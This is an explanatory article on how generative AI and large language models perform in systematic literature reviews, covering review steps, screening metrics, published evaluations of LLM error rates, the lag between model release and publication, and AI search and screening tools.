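# Generative AI in systematic literature reviews: how reliable and explainable it is, and the case for expert oversight

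## What does a systematic review involve, and where does generative AI enter it?

A systematic review finds, selects, appraises and combines all the research on a question by a method fixed in advance. It is the strictest common form of evidence synthesis, the family of methods for combining research findings. Doctors, guideline writers and governments rely on systematic reviews because nobody can keep up with the primary studies, and anyone who gathers studies informally will probably gather a lopsided set. Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026) point out in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* that most clinical guidelines, from blood pressure targets to vaccination schedules, trace back to a systematic review. Drug licensing and insurance coverage also depend on these reviews, so a review has to withstand a legal audit as well as a scientific one, according to Lasserson,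 Thomas and Higgins (2024) in *Chapter 1* of the handbook of Cochrane, an international network of researchers known for rigorous health reviews.

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or other content. In systematic reviews, it nearly always means a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and responds to written instructions. LLMs can now do some version of almost every task in a review, but the step determines how much they help and how serious their errors are.

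### The steps of a review

A team reviewing whether exercise classes prevent falls in older people, for example, first writes a protocol that sets out the question, the criteria for including studies and the planned analysis. Questions about treatments usually follow the PICO template (population, intervention, comparison, outcome). The team publishes the protocol before starting the review because people who already know the trials can unintentionally set criteria that favour the ones they prefer.

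The database search comes next. Cochrane's *Performing the review (C24-C75)*, which sets standards for Cochrane authors, requires searching at least MEDLINE and Embase (two large databases of medical papers) and Cochrane's register of trials, plus public trial registries and the reference lists of included studies. The query joins synonyms with OR and concepts with AND, as in (falls OR falling) AND (exercise OR balance training). The team accepts many irrelevant records in order to miss as few relevant ones as possible. It must record the sources, dates and terms so that others can repeat the search, and must rerun the search if it is more than 12 months old at publication.

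Screening means deciding which of the retrieved records meet the criteria, first from the title and abstract and then from the full text. Borah, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of the time and workers needed to conduct systematic reviews*, examined 195 publications and found that the median review kept 0.93% of the records its search found. Reviewers can simply report how many records they excluded at the first stage, but they need to give an explicit reason for excluding any study that a reader might expect to find in the review.

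The team then records each study's design, population and results in a fixed set of fields, a step called data extraction. It may also have to convert statistics, for example when a trial reports a confidence interval but the analysis needs a standard deviation. If several papers describe the same trial, the team must count it only once.

Risk-of-bias assessment is a structured judgement of how far flaws in a study's design or conduct may have distorted its result. For randomised trials, Cochrane prefers a tool called RoB 2, in which the reviewer works through a series of domains and reaches a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk. Each rating needs a written justification and a source, such as a quotation from the trial report.

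In the synthesis, the team combines the results. If the studies are similar enough, it runs a meta-analysis, a weighted average of their effects in which more precise studies usually count for more. If not, it describes the findings in words and tables. Either way, it rates its certainty in each finding, usually with the GRADE scheme, which considers risk of bias, inconsistency, imprecision, indirectness and publication bias.

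The report of a systematic review follows PRISMA 2020, a 27-item checklist with a flow diagram showing how many records entered and left at each stage. Many teams report their reviews poorly. In *Chapter III* of the Cochrane Handbook, Cumpston, Lasserson and colleagues (2026) cite a survey of 300 reviews from November 2020, fewer than half of which gave any information on a protocol or registration.

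Cochrane will not publish a review by one person. Two people must independently decide which studies are eligible, extract the outcome data and assess risk of bias, with a rule agreed beforehand for settling disagreements. Cochrane says this reduces mistakes and the influence of any one person's biases. A second person is desirable but not mandatory for screening titles and abstracts and for extracting study characteristics. Duplicate extraction is mandatory for outcome data because those numbers directly affect the conclusions. By one estimate, even careful people make errors in about 15% of the data items they extract, though most of the errors are minor.

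All this takes a long time. Borah and colleagues found that reviews took a mean of 67.3 weeks from registered start to publication and had five authors on average. In *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003-2024)*, Li, Wu and Zhang (2025) found that Cochrane's own reviews took a median of 25.7 months from published protocol to published review, and that 64.3% had never been updated. Calendar time overstates the labour, since academics fit reviews around other jobs. In an older study cited by Borah and colleagues, specialists at a private company logged a median of 1,110 hours per review, roughly half a year of full-time work for one person. Some of the delay was avoidable before LLMs arrived. *PARIS* (Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 study in which Clark and colleagues showed that an experienced team using a chain of automation tools could finish a complete review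 in two weeks.

### From ranking tools to agents

Reviewers were using machine learning well before chatbots. In ASReview, a typical older tool, the reviewer labels some records as relevant or irrelevant, and the program learns from those labels and moves the remaining records most likely to be relevant to the top. The reviewer keeps reading and decides when to stop. The program rejects nothing, so a relevant study that it ranks too low is missed only if the reviewer stops before reaching it. It also cannot invent a study, because it only ranks existing records. Wagner, Prester and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Literature Reviews*, describe such models as discriminative, meaning that they classify existing material, whereas generative models produce new material.

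The simplest way to use generative AI in a systematic review is to prompt a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The reviewer gives it the eligibility criteria and an abstract, and asks whether to include the study and why. The prompt may contain only the instructions (zero-shot), add a few worked examples (few-shot), or ask the model to go through the criteria one at a time (chain-of-thought). When there are thousands of records, a short script repeats the prompt for each one. With other prompts, the same model can help frame the question, draft the search query, fill in an extraction form from a trial report, propose risk-of-bias ratings or write up the findings.

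A chatbot that answers from its training alone does not consult any papers. In other systems, a program searches a database, picks out passages that seem relevant to the question and puts them into the prompt, and the model writes an answer that cites them. Elicit and Consensus are specialised tools that broadly work this way. The citations give the reader some provenance by linking statements to their source passages, but they do not show what the search left out. According to *ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), "deep research" tools, which search and write up a topic by themselves, do not record which studies they exclude or where extracted values come from. A reader therefore cannot draw the PRISMA flow diagram from such a report.

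Agents go further and run several steps in a row. An agent decides how to carry out its task, and may write and run code to do so, whereas in a workflow the programmer fixes the order of the steps. PARIS, built by Cruz and colleagues, uses agents within a fixed workflow. A conductor program running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, hands each step to one of 15 specialised LLM agents, which together turn a one-sentence research goal into a draft manuscript. Each agent must save its output to a file, which the conductor checks before the next step starts. Ordinary code does the retrieval and the arithmetic. The run stops at three points so that a person can rule on borderline papers, judge whether the collection of studies is adequate and approve the outline. In one test, on AI chatbots and university students' learning, PARIS took in 388 records and kept 100.

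The team audited PARIS's runs and found incomplete searches, record counts that changed from one agent to the next, and human checkpoint decisions that were unrecorded or delegated. These errors matter more in a chain of steps, because no later step can recover a record that the search missed. PARIS fully supports 8 of the 27 PRISMA items and partly supports 11. So far, only another AI agent has judged the quality of its output.

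Many teams will encounter generative AI in a review platform they already use. Cruz and colleagues compared the vendors' documentation in October 2026. Covidence manages deduplication, screening, extraction and risk-of-bias forms in a workflow built around two human reviewers. Rayyan offers AI help with ranking and extraction, EPPI-Reviewer has an LLM that codes studies, and DistillerSR sells generative screening and extraction that can run with or without a person in the loop. The same product may contain both an older ranking model and an LLM, so "we used AI-assisted screening" could refer to either. The only evidence in the comparison for DistillerSR, EPPI-Reviewer and Elicit was the vendors' own documentation.

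Research has concentrated on screening and data extraction, the laborious middle of the process. Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis*, found 222 evaluations of AI tools, of which 137 dealt with title-and-abstract screening and 58 with data extraction. Their database search closed in February 2025, and newer models have since superseded the ones evaluated. Combining the evidence is a different task. Thomas and Hair write in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* that "summarisation is not synthesis". A synthesis has to give particular weight to a large, well-run trial, which a fluent summary of twenty abstracts doesn't do.

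### Measuring a screener

To score a screener, researchers compare its decisions with a reference standard, a set of answers that human experts have usually made. Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, of which 100 are relevant. That is close to the median yield that Borah and colleagues found. An AI screener with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90% then produces these counts:

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
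|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 95 | 990 | 1,085 |
| Rejected | 5 | 8,910 | 8,915 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity, also known as recall, is the share of relevant records that the screener keeps (95 of 100). Specificity is the share of irrelevant records that it rejects (8,910 of 9,900). Precision is the share of kept records that are relevant (95 of 1,085, or about 9%). The screener has cut the team's reading by nearly nine tenths, but it has wrongly rejected five relevant studies.

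The five wrongly excluded studies are the serious loss. *CARF* (2026), which presents an LLM trained for screening, treats sensitivity as the main measure because later stages typically cannot recover a wrongly excluded study, while full-text reading removes a wrongly included one with little extra work. Whether losing five studies is tolerable depends on which ones they are. At the same 95% sensitivity, a review might miss five tiny trials and reach the same answer, or miss five studies that include the one large trial that would have changed it.

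Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, here 9,005 of 10,000, or about 90%. It is nearly useless for judging screening, because a program that rejected every record would score 99% and find no relevant studies. Even so, 17 of the 29 papers that *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) examined reported accuracy. Only four reported balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 92.5% in the example and 50% for the program that rejects everything.

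The F1 score combines precision and sensitivity in their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

F1 is 0.16 in the example, which looks very poor for a screener that many teams would be glad to have. F1 is a harmonic mean, so it stays close to the lower of its two inputs, and it penalises a wasted minute of reading as heavily as a missed study. *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (2026) also reports F2, which gives more weight to sensitivity. In the example, F2 is 0.32.

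Precision and F1 also depend on the share of relevant records in the test set, even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The model in *CARF*, tested in 2026 on 1,000 records of which 166 were eligible, had a sensitivity of 96.4% and a specificity of 85.7%, much like the example. Its precision was 57% and its F1 score 0.72. With the same sensitivity and specificity on the 10,000 records above, its precision would fall to about 6%. This makes F1 scores hard to compare between papers, so *LLM4SCREENLIT* urges researchers to publish all four counts in the table, known as a confusion matrix, from which readers can calculate the other measures.

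### Accuracy, stability, transparency and explanation

None of these scores shows whether a system would give the same answers if run again, whether anyone else could repeat the work, or why the system excluded a particular trial. Discussions of "trustworthy" AI often fail to distinguish these questions from accuracy in the broad sense of agreement with the reference standard.

Stability is how consistently a system gives the same output when it repeats a task. Research Synthesis Methods, a journal that publishes evaluations of these tools, warns its authors that generative output can vary with the prompt, the model version and chance. Output can vary even when average performance doesn't. If the screener in the example ran twice and missed five studies each time, its sensitivity would be 95% on both runs, but the two sets of five might not overlap. Whether each of those ten studies was kept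 would then depend on which run the team used. A stable system can also be inaccurate, as with the program that rejects everything, which gives the same output on every run but misses every relevant study.

Transparency of method concerns what the team discloses about the procedure as a whole. The journal asks for the prompts, the model's settings, its version and the date of access, along with data and code, much as a team would write down its search strategy. This lets others inspect the method and try to repeat it, but as Cumpston and colleagues note of reviews in general, good reporting cannot improve poor conduct. Conversely, some commercial tools perform well even though the vendor does not disclose which model the tool uses.

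An explanation of a single decision is narrower still, covering only why a record was excluded or where a number came from. Human reviewers are already expected to give reasons for exclusion and support for each risk-of-bias rating. LLMs can produce such explanations in bulk. ReviewPilot, the agent system that Xue and colleagues built, attaches a reason to every screening decision and a source to every extracted value. The source is easier to check, since a reader can open the trial report and see whether the number is there. A stated reason may fit the abstract and still not be a faithful explanation, one that reflects what determined the model's output, because an LLM can write a plausible defence of almost any decision.

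## What have reviews of the evidence found about where generative AI fails?

Several teams have reviewed studies that test LLMs on the steps of a systematic review, and they mostly agree that people still need to check the output and that LLMs perform worst at searching. However, the most detailed error rates come from studies that had serious design flaws and tested models released in 2024 or earlier, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems.

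### The Bond University review

Those error rates come from *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (2025), a review by Clark, Barton and colleagues, a team led from Bond University in Australia. They searched five databases in January 2025 for peer-reviewed studies in which generative AI and people did the same review task. They screened 3,071 records and included 19 studies, 17 in health and two in computer science. They excluded studies in which the AI did only part of a task, such as picking out a trial's population, rather than a whole task, such as screening a set of abstracts.

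| Task | Studies | AI tested | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | 3 | ChatGPT, Bing AI, Perplexity | 68% to 96% of relevant studies missed |
| Title and abstract screening | 7 | ChatGPT, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 8% to 71% of decisions (median 34%) |
| Full-text screening | 1 | GPT-4 | 4% to 46% of decisions |
| Both screening stages together | 2 | GPT-3, GPT-4 Turbo | 1% to 21% of decisions |
| Data extraction | 5 | GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 2 | 4% to 31% of items (median 14%) |
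| Risk of bias, randomised trials | 1 | ChatGPT, Claude | 10% to 15% of judgements |
| Risk of bias, observational studies | 2 | GPT-4 | 40% to 56% of judgements |

An error here means a disagreement with the human reviewers' answer. The reviewers therefore have an error rate of 0% by definition, and any case where they were wrong and the AI was right counts as an AI error.

Generative AI performed worst at searching for studies. The AI searches found between 4% and 32% of the relevant studies, 13% on average. In the only one of the 19 studies to report a time saving, ChatGPT took 5 minutes and Perplexity 57, compared with 644 for the human searchers, but the two chatbots missed 95% and 82% of the relevant studies, respectively. Results also depended on the wording of the prompt. When Wang and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write queries for 112 database searches, the queries missed 92% of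 the relevant studies with the worst of five prompts and 68% with the best.

The full-text figures come from a single 2024 study, in which GPT-4 disagreed with the human reviewers on 46% of English journal articles and 4% of articles in other languages. Each figure is based on 50 reports from one review, so the difference probably reflects the sample more than the language.

In data extraction, the models did well on publication years, countries and participant numbers, but less well on outcome data and descriptions of treatments. This is a problem because the meta-analysis uses the outcome data.

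The apparently sharp contrast in risk-of-bias assessment rests on only three studies: one of 30 randomised trials, one of 307 studies appraised with ROBINS-I (a tool for non-randomised studies), and one of 797 case reports and case series. Clark and colleagues attribute the contrast to trials being easier to judge, but study design may not explain the whole gap, because the appraisal tools also differed and only the study of trials included Claude.

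Clark and colleagues conclude that generative AI is not ready for use in evidence synthesis without human oversight. They advise against using it for searching. They recommend caution and human oversight for screening, extraction and risk-of-bias assessment, and want teams to evaluate a tool before relying on it. They also suggest repeating their review regularly, possibly every year. Three of the ten authors declare that they work on other automation tools for reviews.

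### Why most of the studies scored badly

Clark and colleagues assessed the 19 studies with a modified version of QUADAS-2, a tool for appraising studies of diagnostic tests. These studies compare a new test, such as a blood test, with an established diagnosis. In the modified version, the AI replaces the new test and the human reviewers' decision replaces the diagnosis.

The tool covers four domains: how the researchers chose the reviews to test on, how they ran the AI, how the people did their part, and whether differences between the AI and human procedures could have distorted the comparison. It also covers whether the findings would apply to other kinds of review and whether an ordinary review team could repeat the work.

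Most studies had a high or unclear risk of bias in how they chose reviews. They typically tested the AI on a single review or on a convenience sample of reviews the researchers had at hand. Many also rated poorly on applicability because their samples were small or their topics narrow. A screening tool that works on drug trials, whose abstracts follow a standard pattern, could easily do worse on housing policy or school meals.

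Most studies also had a high or unclear risk of bias in how they ran the AI, which tends to raise scores. The researchers usually knew the right answers already, and some rewrote their prompts during the evaluation to improve performance. If a team tries ten prompts on the same 500 abstracts and reports only the best score, part of that prompt's lead is luck with those abstracts and will disappear on the next review. The usual precaution is to tune the prompt on one set of records and score it on a separate set. A team screening for a new review has no known answers to tune against, so it should expect a lower score than the published one.

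That would make the error rates in the table too low for the models tested. But mistakes in the human answers inflate the AI's measured error rates, and Clark and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out studies of partial tasks may understate what the AI can do. These 19 studies are not enough to tell which effect is larger.

A later and larger survey, *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, by Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, found the same weakness. Its search ran up to December 2025, and it included 229 studies covering 440 separate tasks. For 439 of those tasks (99.8%), Lai and colleagues found no statement that the researchers had locked the test set, meaning fixed it and put it aside, before they started improving the prompt. Some teams may have done so without reporting it, but readers cannot tell. Reporting of model details was also poor, with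 a mean score of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### How a combined error rate can mislead

The screening error rates in the table combine relevant studies that the AI rejected with irrelevant records that it kept, although rejecting a relevant study is a much more serious mistake.

The highest and lowest error rates in the review show how this measure can mislead. The highest, 71%, came from a 2024 study by Tran and colleagues, who had set up GPT-3.5 Turbo to favour sensitivity. It kept 17,330 irrelevant records but lost only 15 of 1,926 relevant ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 1%, in another 2024 study, by Oami and colleagues. It kept only 133 irrelevant records but lost 8 of 41 relevant studies. Rejecting all 16,669 records in that study would have produced an even lower error rate, about 0.2%. Neither result is much use to a review team, because the first setup removed only about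 15% of the reading and the second missed too many relevant studies.

The same thing happened in a third 2024 study, by Issaiy and colleagues, in which non-expert human screeners and ChatGPT screened identical records. The non-experts had a combined error rate of 6%, compared with 31% for ChatGPT, but they missed 56 of the 148 relevant studies, while ChatGPT missed 8.

The abstract of the Bond review is confusing about how often AI wrongly excludes relevant studies, so readers need the results table. The abstract gives "incorrect inclusion decisions" as 0% to 29% (median 10%) and "incorrect exclusion decisions" as 1% to 83% (median 28%). In the table, the first range is the share of relevant studies that the AI wrongly excluded, and the second is the share of irrelevant records that it kept. Someone who read only the abstract could easily conclude that the AI typically excluded 28% of the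 relevant studies, nearly three times the actual median of 10%.

Choosing a model by its overall accuracy can also mean missing relevant studies. In one set of 9,695 software-engineering articles that *LLM4SCREENLIT* reanalysed, the most accurate LLM missed 63.3% of the relevant studies. The reanalysis also ranked the models by a measure that gives a missed study ten times the weight of an unnecessary read, and the top model on that measure missed 5.8%.

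### Where the other reviews agree and differ

Rashid, Yi and colleagues published a similar review, *Role of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Assisting Systematic Review Process*, in *Value in Health*. They searched up to March 2025, two months later than Clark and colleagues, and included 30 studies. They also accepted studies that compared one AI tool with another. They advise against using generative AI to search for or select studies, because it retrieved irrelevant articles and gave inconsistent results. They found mixed evidence on using it to assess risk of bias.

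Rashid and colleagues consider generative AI effective for data extraction, even with complex information, whereas Clark and colleagues saw performance drop on complex items. The two reviews also disagree about the quality of the research. Rashid and colleagues rated the screening studies as generally high quality, using their own modification of QUADAS-2. QUADAS-2 was written for medical tests, so each team had to decide what counts as a flaw in an AI study, and those decisions may account for some of the disagreement. Clark and colleagues' harsher rating looks closer to the truth, because their reasons are specific and the later finding about locked test sets supports them.

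The scoping review by Harasgama and colleagues, published in the Journal of Medical Internet Research (JMIR) in March 2026, is much larger, with 222 articles. A scoping review maps what researchers have studied, and this one did not appraise the quality of the articles, so it adds little on error rates. It is more useful for showing gaps in the research. Only one article reported a randomised trial of a tool, only nine measured how much screening work a tool saved, and few tested a tool in a real review. Harasgama and colleagues also found no study that compared an LLM-based tool with an older machine-learning tool. That may be too strong, since *LLM4SCREENLIT* lists several papers that compare LLMs with older algorithms, including one that compared 18 LLMs with a random forest, a common machine-learning method. Harasgama and colleagues reach the same conclusion as Clark and colleagues, that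 the tools should assist human reviewers and not replace them.

The second JMIR review, *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice* (Yarar, Addis and colleagues, May 2026), covers 42 systematic reviews that report clinicians' and researchers' concerns. Most of these concerns are about health care generally, and only a small share are about evidence synthesis. Technical capability came up most often, followed by ethical, legal and societal problems, and then costs. The review can't confirm the error rates, because how often people raise a concern doesn't measure how often the technology fails.

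Yarar and colleagues rated 40 of the 42 reviews "critically low" and the other two "low" on AMSTAR-2, a 16-question checklist for systematic reviews. Only six had a protocol. Much of the literature that warns about AI weakening research standards therefore falls short of those standards itself. The review also shows that a recent search doesn't guarantee recent evidence. Yarar and colleagues updated their search in February 2026, but 36 of the 42 reviews date from 2023 or 2024 and none from 2026.

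Agreement between reviews is weaker support than it looks, because they draw on overlapping studies. *LLM4SCREENLIT* examined two earlier reviews of LLM screening. *Evaluating large language models for title/abstract screening*, by Kim, Rickard and colleagues, includes 14 relevant papers, and *Evaluating Large Language Models for Literature Screening*, by Sandner, Fontana and colleagues (2025), includes 11. Five papers appear in both. The reviews by Clark and colleagues and by Rashid and colleagues probably overlap too, because their searches were close together.

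Authors who like a tool often say that it isn't good enough to work alone. *PRISMA-LLM* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) examined 888 papers on review automation published up to mid-2025. Of the 118 LLM papers whose overall verdict was purely positive, 52% reported that the system fell short of the reliability or performance needed for its intended job. Zabaleta and Lin distinguish between a tool being useful and being fit to take over a task, which may explain why the same literature produces both enthusiastic abstracts and cautious reviews. Commercial products had the least evidence. Among papers published since 2023, 38% of those on software products reported no evaluation, compared with 9.3% of those on LLMs.

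### The lag between a model's release and a published review

The newest model in the Bond review, published in April 2025, is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. It is now about two and a half years old. The oldest model, GPT-3, dates from 2020.

This lag is typical. Researchers test a model that has been out for some time, then write up the results and wait for a journal to publish them. A review team can't find those papers until they are available, and its own review then goes through the same process. Lai, Lin and Liu (2026) finished testing for *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* in February 2025, and the paper appeared 19 months later, in September 2026. Any review that includes it will appear later still. Harasgama and colleagues took 13 months to get from their database search to publication.

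Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, examined 11,628 medical papers on LLMs. For each paper that named a model, they measured the time from the release of the newest model named to the paper's publication. This lag rose from an average of about four months in early 2023 to about 18 months in the second quarter of 2026. Reviews did particularly badly, with 64.8% of those with a measurable lag naming a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 15.6% of preprints. Only 27% of reviews name a model in the title or abstract, so the 64.8% figure describes a minority of them.

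Speeding up journals would remove only part of the delay. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, studied 1,845 publications that evaluated LLMs in many fields and split each model's age at publication into its age when the journal received the paper and the time the journal took after that. By 2026, 97% of publications whose model had an identifiable successor appeared after that successor's release. Among the journal articles in this group with usable dates, 80.6% evaluated a model that already had a successor at submission. Preprints used somewhat newer models. After adjustment for year and source, their newest model was about 109 days younger at posting than the newest model in a journal paper was at submission. By excluding preprints, Clark and colleagues kept out work without peer review but also some of the most current results.

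Many researchers did not use the strongest model available at the time of testing. In *Frontier Lag* (2026), Gringras audited 18,574 papers and used a general index of capability to compare the models they tested with the best public model at the time. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind. The gap was 3.52 points in the 746 papers that gave their test dates, so the larger figure depends partly on estimated dates, but there was a gap in both cases. Papers also omit settings that affect performance. Only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, stated whether reasoning was switched on.

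### Which findings apply to current systems

Gabashvili points out that a newer model does not automatically make an old result wrong. But some of the reviews' conclusions depend heavily on how strong the model is, while others hardly depend on it at all.

The choice of model affects the error rates for screening, extraction and risk-of-bias assessment more than it affects the other findings. The Bond review includes a 2024 study in which Matsui and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same 4,527 records. With GPT-4, the share of irrelevant records wrongly kept fell from 59% to 15%, but the share of relevant studies lost rose from 7% to 16%. GPT-4 was therefore more accurate overall but had lower sensitivity, which is the measure that matters most. A team that moves to a newer model should check sensitivity again, even if the model scores better on every general benchmark.

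Extraction accuracy also varied widely between models of the same period. On an identical set of 160 data items, Claude 2 made errors in 4% and ChatGPT, running GPT-4, in 31%, so a single error rate for AI extraction would have been misleading even in 2024. The improvement from one generation to the next can be small. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models*, Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues (2026) extracted information from 536 papers and measured an accuracy of about 78% for GPT-4.1 and 82% for GPT-5. They suggest that where LLMs agree with each other but not with the human data, the human data may contain the mistake. If so, even a model that made no errors would score below 100% on that test.

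The findings on searching are the least transferable, because they depended on what each system could do as well as on its model. Bing AI and Perplexity, which could search the web, each missed 82% of the relevant studies in tests where ChatGPT missed 95% or 96%. An agent that runs a query, reads the results and revises its terms is doing a different task from a 2023 chatbot asked to write a query in one go. The 4% to 32% in the Bond review is therefore not evidence of whether such an agent would be reliable.

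The criticisms of study design still apply. If researchers tune a prompt on one convenient review and report the combined error rate, the result will be weak evidence whichever model they use. There are also still too few tests in real reviews and too few measurements of time saved. *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* was meant to replace outdated screening results with tests of the leading models of mid-2025, but newer models have since overtaken those.

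These reviews gave two reasons for human oversight. The first, that the AI made too many mistakes, has weakened with every new generation of models. The second was that there were too few sound studies to show when a team could safely leave a task to the AI. Lai and colleagues' survey suggests that this was still true at the end of 2025, despite more than ten times as many studies as Clark and colleagues had included. The lack of sound studies is a good reason to keep checking the output, but it does not show that current models do the work badly. A review team can gather some of the missing evidence itself by having people screen a random sample of its records and comparing their decisions with those of the model it intends to use.

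## Can AI find and select the right studies?

In published tests, LLMs select studies much better than they find them. Recent models have kept nearly all the relevant records in some test sets, usually along with many irrelevant ones, but their performance varies a lot with the topic and the instructions. There is less evidence on searching, and a study missed at that stage is harder to recover because the screener never sees it.

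### Why a plausible query misses studies

A Boolean query keeps a record only if it matches every concept joined by AND, so missing synonyms for any one concept can exclude relevant papers. If a query has three concepts, the synonyms for each catch 95% of the relevant papers, and the misses are independent, the query finds 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 of them, or about 86%. In the review of falls, the query (falls OR falling) AND (exercise OR balance training) reads well, but it misses any trial whose record mentions tai chi without using either "exercise" or "balance training", and nobody looking at the query or its results would see that those trials were missing.

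An LLM can suggest "tai chi" as a search term, and probably more synonyms than most people would think of. But if it writes the query from its training alone, it can't determine which terms retrieve relevant records and which retrieve thousands of useless ones. *Comprehensive Systematic and Scoping Review Searches and AI Tools* (Wills, 2026) describes how a search specialist finds this out by testing the keywords extensively and looking at what they retrieve.

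An LLM may also invent subject headings, which are labels that a database attaches to papers on a topic whatever words the papers use. Each database has its own list of headings. If OR joins an invented heading to real terms, the search can still run and look normal, but the heading finds no papers. Wills would therefore check every heading in every database. Wills, a practitioner, estimates without measurements that this would take about as long as translating the search by hand.

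Splitting the writing of a search query into steps seems to help. In *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies*, Nasser and El-Hajj Fuleihan (2026) had an LLM break down the review's objective, extract the PICO elements, expand the terms for each concept and then assemble the query. Average recall was 0.9 on part of the LEADSInstruct benchmark. This is probably a real improvement on the ChatGPT queries tested by Wang and colleagues (2023), which missed at least 68% of the relevant studies, although the test sets differ. However, the abstract doesn't report precision, and a query can reach high recall by returning more records than any team could screen. A recall of 0.9 also leaves little room for mistakes during screening. If the screener has 95% sensitivity, the review ends up with about 86% of the relevant studies.

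Most of these tests use medical reviews. *A Collection of Systematic Reviews in Computer Science* (2026) should make it easier to test queries outside medicine, since it pairs 1,212 reviews with their original Boolean queries and more than 100,000 references.

### Search tools that take a question in plain language

Elicit and Undermind take a question in ordinary language and look for papers with a similar meaning, so a search for exercise can turn up a trial of tai chi. According to the UBC Wiki, Undermind uses language models to pick out key papers and themes in the first results, then refines the search. In *From Fixed Search Workflows to Agentic Academic Search*, Tay (2026) places Undermind in a first generation of tools that follow a workflow designed in advance, and thinks the field may be moving towards agents.

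Even a very capable agent can't return a paper that is missing from its index. The EPPI Centre, a London research group that develops review methods, points out that Elicit, Undermind and Consensus all rely heavily on Semantic Scholar, a free index of academic papers with uneven coverage across disciplines. A gap in that index can affect all three tools, so running them all is a weaker cross-check than it appears. A tool that can read only the abstract of a paywalled paper will also miss the study if its relevance is clear only from the methods section.

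*Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Systematic Reviews* measured how much Elicit finds, using the included studies of four published reviews:

| | Elicit: average (range) | Original searches: average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 37.9% (25.5% to 69.2%) | 93.5% (87.2% to 98.0%) |
| Precision | 39.6% (26.7% to 46.2%) | 7.55% (0.65% to 14.7%) |

At these averages, for every 100 relevant studies, Elicit would find about 38 and return fewer than 60 irrelevant papers, while the original searches would find about 94 and return more than 1,100 irrelevant ones. Elicit is a pleasant way to start reading on a topic, but the teams would have missed most of the relevant studies if they had relied on it alone. It also found some eligible studies that the original searches had missed, so it is worth using as a supplement. The abstract doesn't give the test date or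 version, and Elicit changes often, so the figures may not apply to the current product.

There is even less evidence on Undermind. Nekolaichuk (2026), in *The Elephant in the Room*, set out to compare it with the searches in 50 exercise-science reviews, running each question twice to see whether the results repeat. According to the abstract for a June 2026 conference talk, the analysis was still under way. Until such results appear, a team using Undermind can't say what share of the relevant studies the tool is likely to find, or whether a colleague entering the same question would get the same papers.

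### Turning eligibility criteria into a prompt

Screening prompts usually contain the review's title, its inclusion and exclusion criteria, and the record's title and abstract. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues, 2025) tested six LLMs with prompts of this kind. A script turned each review's criteria into numbered lists, inserted one record at a time and limited the answer to a few tokens, enough for "include" or "exclude". If a model returned an error or an unreadable answer even after repeated queries, the script kept the record.

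The wording of the prompt affects how readily a model includes records. Sanghera and colleagues tested prompts with five levels of bias towards inclusion, from none to extreme. As the bias grew, the models kept more relevant records, but precision tended to fall. The best level differed between models, so a prompt that suits one can work poorly for another.

More detailed instructions don't always help either. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* (Adam, Abosabie and colleagues, 2026) tested 515 prompts on three open models from 2024: two versions of Llama 3 and a Mistral model. Adding the selection criteria raised the F1 score by about 8 percentage points, but sensitivity was higher with short prompts that gave less detail about the review, perhaps because a model with vague instructions keeps more papers, relevant or not. The prompts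 with the best F1 scores kept only 72.2% of the relevant papers, so tuning the prompt for F1 would have made the review worse.

Criteria that seem obvious to an expert can also mislead a model. In *Evaluating ChatGPT and Claude for AI-Assisted Title/Abstract Screening*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 screened 992 references on cardiovascular disease, using five questions drawn from the criteria. On the first pass, GPT-5.5 missed 84 of the 98 references that human reviewers had included. In 80 of those cases, it classed a patient registry or database as a non-human study. Claude missed 12, also because it didn't recognise registries and administrative databases as eligible designs. One clarifying sentence might have prevented most of these errors, but a team would know to add it only after checking the rejected records. Repeating the run would not have exposed the problem, since ChatGPT gave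 identical results each time.

### Tests on real search results

The study by Sanghera and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest because its six models all date from 2024 or earlier: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3 70B. But it still clearly shows how the test set affects the score. The team reran the searches from all 23 reviews in one 2023 issue of the Cochrane Library. They first tested the models on 800 records, about a third of them relevant, and the best precision was 0.927. They then tested five of the models on all of the roughly 120,000 search results, of which only about 0.2% were relevant.

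On the full data, sensitivity ranged from 0.756 to 1.000 and precision from 0.004 to 0.096. At the lowest precision, a reviewer would have to read 250 kept records to find one relevant study. Precision fell because relevant records were much rarer, not because the models had become worse at reading abstracts. Researchers call this problem class imbalance, and it affects every real search.

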